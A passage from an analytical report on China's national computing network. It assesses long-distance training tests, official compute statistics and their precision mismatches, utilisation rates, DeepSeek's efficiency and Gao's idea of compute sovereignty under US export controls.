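The tests strongly support Liu's point about network quality. Competing traffic cut the speed by more than half, and reserving capacity restored nearly all of it. But the 98% figure depends on a larger batch of 128 text sequences per step instead of 30. Batches of that size are normal when a company trains a large model from scratch, though a small job may need smaller ones.

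The settings listed in the white paper may contain an error. They show the overlap of sending and calculating as switched off for the larger batch. Yet adding the second centre lengthened each step by only 4.4 seconds for that batch, compared with 7.7 seconds for the smaller one, although over four times as much data had to pass between the centres. Overlap would explain the shorter delay.

The more serious problem is that Liu wants networks to compensate for weak Chinese chips, but the 98% test used American ones. A separate run added four Chinese cards to the 24 Nvidia chips and reached 95% of the original speed per card. That is encouraging for mixed hardware but is weak evidence for how a cluster of thousands of Chinese chips would perform. The tests also measured only speed, so they can't show whether a long run would survive faults or produce an equally good model.

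Bandwidth may not prevent a larger version. By the same estimate, each group of 24 chips sends about 0.65 Gbit/s on average, so 10,000 chips would need about 270 Gbit/s. Liu says a single wavelength of light in a fibre can carry 400 Gbit/s, which would be enough for that average, though faster chips would need more and bursts of traffic would exceed the average.

The best evidence at a larger scale comes from a test over a much shorter distance. *Real-World Validation of Long-Haul Cross-Datacenter Network for Large Language Model Training* (Lei, Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a performance loss of 3% when using 1,024 GPUs in two data centres 120 km apart. Searches found no published test that used thousands of Chinese chips across thousands of kilometres.

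Even a perfect network could only combine the computing power of existing chips. If a Chinese chip does half the work of the best foreign one, two centres with 10,000 Chinese chips each, working together at 98% efficiency, would match 9,800 of the foreign chips. That could be very useful for a job that needs all the chips at once, but the country would have to make, house and power about twice as many chips.

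The white paper predicts little demand for long-distance training of giant models. Companies that build those models prefer identical chips in one building, or at least in one city. The paper identifies smaller jobs that need a few dozen chips as the network's market. Gao's laboratory is also promoting closer links between chips through supernodes. It published a white paper on them in July 2026, and Gao called them a new paradigm for building AI infrastructure, according to 科学网's *算力网系列白皮书之《超节点定义与实践白皮书》发布* (2026). A network can still send whole jobs to such machines, which is easier than spreading one job over several of them.

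### Filling idle centres

Pooling is useful in practice because it makes use of idle machines. Wen Wei Po reports that demand exceeds supply in eastern China while some capacity in the west is unused, and that many centres operate as isolated "compute islands". Cao Zhiguang, a vice-president of Sugon's Henan subsidiary, told Xinhua that shifting work between centres and smoothing out peaks had raised use across the network from under 50% to full load.

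If that is right, the same machines now do more than twice as much work, a far larger gain than any improvement in long-distance training could bring. But Cao's company runs the Zhengzhou node, and he gave no dates or method of measurement. According to the same article, daily use of AI models in China was more than 140 trillion tokens in March 2026, over 1,000 times the level of two years earlier. With demand growing that fast, many centres would have filled up without a scheduler.

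Pooling will also yield less as idle capacity runs out, because a company with no spare chips has nothing to contribute. Tang told China Securities Journal that Tencent had long been short of compute. According to the same article, the company's president, Martin Lau (刘炽平), said on an earnings call that a limited supply of GPUs had held back its capital spending in 2025. Tang still considers better use of existing machines the right response to the shortage.

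Private buyers may not wait for a national scheduler. Fang Lei, whose company DataCanvas rents out compute, told the same newspaper that fast dedicated networks already let a customer combine capacity from several providers. He thinks customers should decide how to divide their work, because they care most about the cost. He would have the state supply the connections and leave the scheduling to the market.

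## Chinese AI strategy and whether compute measures power

The Chinese state has committed itself to a national computing network, regardless of how private buyers and providers divide the work. Its decisions since 2021 show which of Gao's views officials share. The resulting capacity figures can be used to test the fourth premise, that the computing capacity a country builds and connects measures its power.

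### The policy sequence

The National Development and Reform Commission launched the national integrated computing network in 2021, according to *China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*, a brief from the Berlin research institute MERICS. East Data, West Computing followed in 2022 with eight hubs. Cost was part of the rationale from the start, since the west offered cheaper land and electricity.

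In October 2023 the industry ministry and five other central bodies set numerical targets, which appear in English in CSET's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023). The last row below is the product of the first two.

| Target | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute (EFLOPS) | 220 | 260 | 300 |
| Share that is intelligent compute | 25% | 30% | 35% |
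| Implied intelligent compute (EFLOPS) | 55 | 78 | 105 |

By contrast, the National People's Congress' *China 15th Five Year Plan* (2026), which covers 2026 to 2030, has no EFLOPS target in its section on compute. The section provides for "orderly" construction, stronger national monitoring and scheduling, government purchases of computing services, and lower costs for small firms. The government commits only to assessing the case (论证) for ultra-large AI clusters. The chapter treats compute together with algorithms and data, the same three elements that Gao lists.

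Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), sees the plan as an attempt to get more work out of existing hardware. She thinks the state can do little more to speed up chip research, but it can reduce waste.

On 28 April 2026 the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body, listed computing infrastructure among six national networks that China should build faster, along with water, power, communications, urban pipelines and logistics. China Daily's *Xi chairs CPC leadership meeting on economic situation and work* (2026) reports the list alongside measures to raise domestic demand, and Xinhua's *China's massive infrastructure push targets domestic demand, growth stabilization* (2026) gives raising demand as the motive. A wish to support the construction industry could alone explain much of this list.

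By August the planning commission was working on finance for the six networks, which could attract 25 trillion yuan ($3.7 trillion) over five years, according to Caixin Global (2026). Compute is probably a small part of that. Wen Wei Po cites an unattributed estimate of more than 400 billion yuan for computing infrastructure in 2026. At 400 billion yuan a year, five years of spending would come to 2 trillion, or 8% of the total.

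### How far Gao influenced policy

Gao has had direct access to China's leaders. He lectured at the Politburo's study session on AI on 31 October 2018 and sat on the committee that advised the government on its national AI plan. But the official account, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), records only that he explained the subject and offered suggestions. Xi's speech at the session contains no goal for compute. The closest thing to one is its call for "intelligent information infrastructure".

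In that speech, Xi said he wanted core AI technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands" and described AI as a means of gaining the initiative in global technological competition. Gao repeated the first idea in his 2025 essay and applied the second to compute. He may have suggested both in his lecture, but in the published record Xi expressed them first.

A lecture to the Politburo is also weaker evidence of influence than it sounds. Study sessions take place roughly every six weeks and always include an outside expert, according to CSET. The newsletter ChinaTalk notes that when officials cite the sessions in later policies, as the industry ministry did in its 2021 guidance on blockchain, they cite the leader's comments. When the Politburo returned to AI in April 2025, Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University gave the lecture, according to CSET's translation of the official account.

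The order of events doesn't suggest that Gao's essay changed policy either. He recommended speeding up a national computing network about four years after the planning commission launched one. The 2023 action plan called compute a "new productive force" sixteen months before Gao ranked it as a key productive force.

Others made similar arguments. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) had linked compute to economic output in its white papers. Zhang Yunquan of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a delegate to China's top political advisory body, complained that the country's compute was spread across too many competing models. According to MERICS, he wanted the state to coordinate resources as it once had for nuclear weapons and satellites.

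Gao's influence on how the state carries out the policy is better documented than his influence on the policy itself. His laboratory supplies the National Data Administration with the database behind national monitoring, which the Five-Year Plan makes a priority. MERICS describes C2NET as a key part of the national programme and sees a visit by Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang as a sign of the laboratory's growing importance. Gao may also have shaped decisions in private, but the Party publishes little of the advice it receives. The public evidence shows that he is a prominent adviser who agreed with the policy and helped carry it out, but no decision can be traced to him.

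### Two official totals

The National Data Administration put China's intelligent compute at 90 EFLOPS at the end of 2024. The industry ministry put it at 788 EFLOPS (FP16) in mid-2025. The second figure is nearly nine times the first, too large a difference to be explained by six months of new capacity.

Most of the gap comes from numerical precision. The 2023 action plan doesn't specify a precision, but its glossary equates 1 EFLOPS with five Tianhe-2A supercomputers. Each has a peak speed of about 100 PFLOPS at FP64, so five make 0.5 EFLOPS at FP64 and roughly 1 EFLOPS at FP32. The plan's figures therefore appear to be in FP32. The 90 EFLOPS figure seems to belong to the same series, since it is close to the 78 EFLOPS that the plan implied for 2024.

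Nvidia's A100 is no faster at FP32 than at FP64, so a centre full of A100s would count for sixteen times as much in the ministry's FP16 series as in a series measured at either of those precisions. The ratio is lower for some other chips, and a mix of chips could easily produce a factor of eight or nine. Even if China had doubled its capacity in those six months, a factor of 4.4 would remain unexplained. Differences in which centres the two agencies count may explain some of that.

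Mixing the two series greatly exaggerates growth. The 2,185 EFLOPS that the Chongqing commentary cites for 2026 is an FP16 figure. Comparing it with the 90 EFLOPS of 2024 implies 24-fold growth in under two years, while comparing it with the FP16 figure for mid-2025 implies about 2.8-fold growth, which is still very fast.

### China's share of world compute

Comparing countries' shares of the world total avoids part of this problem, if the same method is used for every country. In an estimate reported in 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI put the United States at about 70% of the world's AI compute and China at about 15%. Searches found no newer estimate that covers both countries. Such figures depend on what owners disclose and on whether compute is assigned to countries by the location of the machines or by their ownership.

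In September 2026 the engineer Wu Hequan forecast that China could have 30% of world compute by 2030, according to IT之家's *中国工程院院士邬贺铨：2030 年中国算力有望占到全球 30%* (2026). The report doesn't give his method or specify whether he meant AI compute alone. If he did, and if China started from 15% in 2025, its annual growth factor would have to be about 15% higher than the world's. For example, if world capacity doubled every year, China's would have to grow to 2.3 times its size every year.

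Epoch estimates that the United States had 4.7 times as much AI compute as China. If compute measured AI strength directly, the American lead would be enormous, yet Gao places China in the first tier of AI countries. A supporter of the fourth premise could reply that the quality of the best model is only one kind of strength. More compute also lets a country run more experiments and serve more users, so a large gap could matter even when the best models are close. That reply is fair, but it makes compute one of several indicators of AI strength.

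The US and Chinese governments also differ in their control over computing power. Tian Feng, who heads a research institute, told Wen Wei Po that private companies own most American AI infrastructure and that the US government doesn't schedule its use. He considers China's state-run scheduling an advantage. But the Chinese state can currently monitor far more capacity than it can assign, so neither government directs all of its country's computing power.

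### Doing more with less

DeepSeek is the usual example of how better methods can replace hardware. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula 6 × *N* × *D*, counting only the parameters in use, that took

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

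A model that used all 671 billion parameters for every token would have needed about 6.0 × 10^25 operations to train, or 18 times as many. On a machine rated at 1,000 PFLOPS and working at 40% of that speed, training would have taken 4.7 years instead of 95 days. The denser model would probably have been somewhat better, so the reduction in computation for equal quality is less than 18-fold.

Savings on this scale could outweigh the American lead in hardware if China kept the methods to itself. But DeepSeek publishes much of its work, so American companies can use the same methods on more chips. Cheaper training also tends to increase demand for compute, because more organisations can afford to build and use models. The objection therefore refutes the claim that compute is sufficient, but not the weaker claim that it is necessary, since V3 still needed a large cluster.

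One chapter of the Five-Year Plan provides for both more compute and research into making training and inference (running a finished model) more efficient.

### Idle machines and the wrong kind of compute

A country's total computing capacity is like the rated output of its power stations, which differs from the electricity they generate. Suppose one country has 1,000 EFLOPS and uses 20% of it, while another has 400 EFLOPS and uses 60%. The first gets 200 EFLOPS of work and the second gets 240, although the first has two and a half times the capacity.

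GPU utilization rates as low as 20% are plausible for some users. Fang Lei of DataCanvas told China Securities Journal that most customers, apart from foundation model companies, rarely use more than 20% of their GPUs' capacity in a single business application. He compared them to someone who rents a car for a month and drives it for two or three days. Fang has an interest in making this comparison because he sells a service that charges for work done instead of rental time. His billing unit is 312 TFLOPS for one hour, which equals an hour on an A100 at FP16.

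Capacity targets can cause waste. Schaefer writes in DigiChina that local governments raced to build data centres to meet regional and national targets, often without regard to demand or the local power supply. This is a serious problem for the fourth premise, because once officials treat capacity as a sign of success, they have a reason to build it whether or not anyone needs it, and total capacity becomes a worse measure of strength. The central government saw the risk early, and its 2023 action plan required closer scrutiny of new projects in areas where data centres were less than half full.

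Schaefer also cites CAICT data that put China's cloud utilisation at about 28%, compared with about 60% in the United States. She attributes the gap to state companies and agencies that keep their own servers. The figure therefore seems to measure how widely organisations use cloud services, and it does not show that 72% of Chinese chips are idle.

Spare machines have some value as a reserve, for instance when a sudden need arises or foreign suppliers stop selling. But AI chips lose value quickly as better ones appear, so a country can't store compute for long the way it stores oil.

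The action plan's total also combines general-purpose, intelligent and supercomputing capacity, which do different jobs. Under its 2025 target, 65% of the total would not be intelligent compute. By the plan's conversion, 1 EFLOPS equals about two million ordinary laptops, which would be useless for training a large model. Recent official totals that count only intelligent compute are better in this respect, but 100 small clusters still count the same as one large cluster of equal total capacity.

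### Use across the economy

Even a computer that is kept busy and suits its workload adds little to national strength if its output isn't useful. The 2023 action plan recognises this and defines a measure called "compute penetration", meaning how widely and deeply an industry or region uses compute. It promises a significant rise in compute penetration in industry and finance. But its table of annual targets includes a figure only for total EFLOPS, which is much easier to count, and none for penetration.

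Token consumption is one possible measure of use. Rao Shaoyang of China Telecom's research institute expects China to consume 10^17 tokens in 2026 and more than 3.5 × 10^19 in 2030, according to IT之家. That is a 350-fold increase, which means growing about 4.3-fold each year. The article gives annual growth of nearly twelve times, which doesn't fit these figures. Tokens are closer to actual use than FLOPS are, but they don't measure value, since a model that needs 10,000 tokens to answer a question isn't ten times as useful as one that needs 1,000.

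CAICT's white papers link compute to national strength more directly, by associating more compute with greater economic output. The association is real but doesn't show that compute causes growth. Rich economies can afford more computers and have more large companies that need them. Spending on building a data centre also counts towards GDP, even if the centre later stands empty.

The planners of East Data, West Computing put data centres in poorer western regions partly for the cheap electricity, but many of the users are in the east. Measuring growth around the centres would therefore miss much of the benefit. Comparing similar companies with and without subsidised compute would be a more informative test.

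Even if compute doesn't explain past growth, supporters can argue that AI will make it far more important than it has been, as electricity became more important once factories had motors. They may well be right, but correlations from the years before large AI models can't establish that.

### Compute sovereignty

Gao's idea of compute sovereignty addresses the problem that a country's raw compute total may include compute it does not control. The table applies his three tests to two hypothetical centres in Guizhou, both run by a Chinese telecoms company.

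| | Centre with Nvidia chips | Centre with Ascend chips |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | Passes | Passes |
| Operator | Passes | Passes |
| Chips | Fails, because the supplier is American | Passes, because the supplier is Chinese |
| Main effect of US export controls | The operator may be unable to expand or replace its machines | Huawei may be unable to make enough chips |

Under US controls, the first centre's existing chips keep working, and the operator loses capacity only as they fail. The greater harm is that the centre can't grow while its competitors do. If everyone else's capacity doubled each year, a centre that didn't grow would fall to one sixteenth of its original relative size after four years.

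US export rules are also hard to predict. The US government restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and a year later extended the restrictions to Nvidia's A800 and H800, as MERICS reports. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the weaker H20, and that summer it allowed them again. A centre that uses Nvidia chips therefore depends on decisions in Washington even when sales are legal.

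The second centre can buy its chips without a US licence, but American policy still affects it. The US limits exports of the equipment that Chinese factories need to make advanced chips, which reduces the number Huawei can supply. In May 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security also warned that using certain Ascend chips could break American rules. The warning is unlikely to stop a telecoms company in Guizhou, but it could deter a foreign customer or partner.

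China also wants computing centres abroad. The National People's Congress included "offshore" compute facilities in the Five-Year Plan as something to explore, and the 2023 action plan encouraged Chinese companies to build in Belt and Road countries. Such centres could meet Gao's criteria for operator and chips, but not for territory. China would gain customers and influence from them, but another government could seize them or shut them down.

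Sovereignty and performance can also conflict. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800 chips, which fail Gao's third test, yet the model became the best-known evidence of Chinese strength in AI. But by the time DeepSeek released it, US rules had barred further H800 sales to China, so the company couldn't count on getting more of the chips.

None of the national totals above separates Chinese chips from foreign ones, so they can't show how much of China's compute would pass all three tests. Gao's list also leaves out software. MERICS notes that Chinese developers have long relied on American frameworks such as PyTorch, and that officials worried about losing access to them. Tian told Wen Wei Po that China should now prioritize its own scheduling software, because domestic chips are of limited use in the network until software can combine different types.
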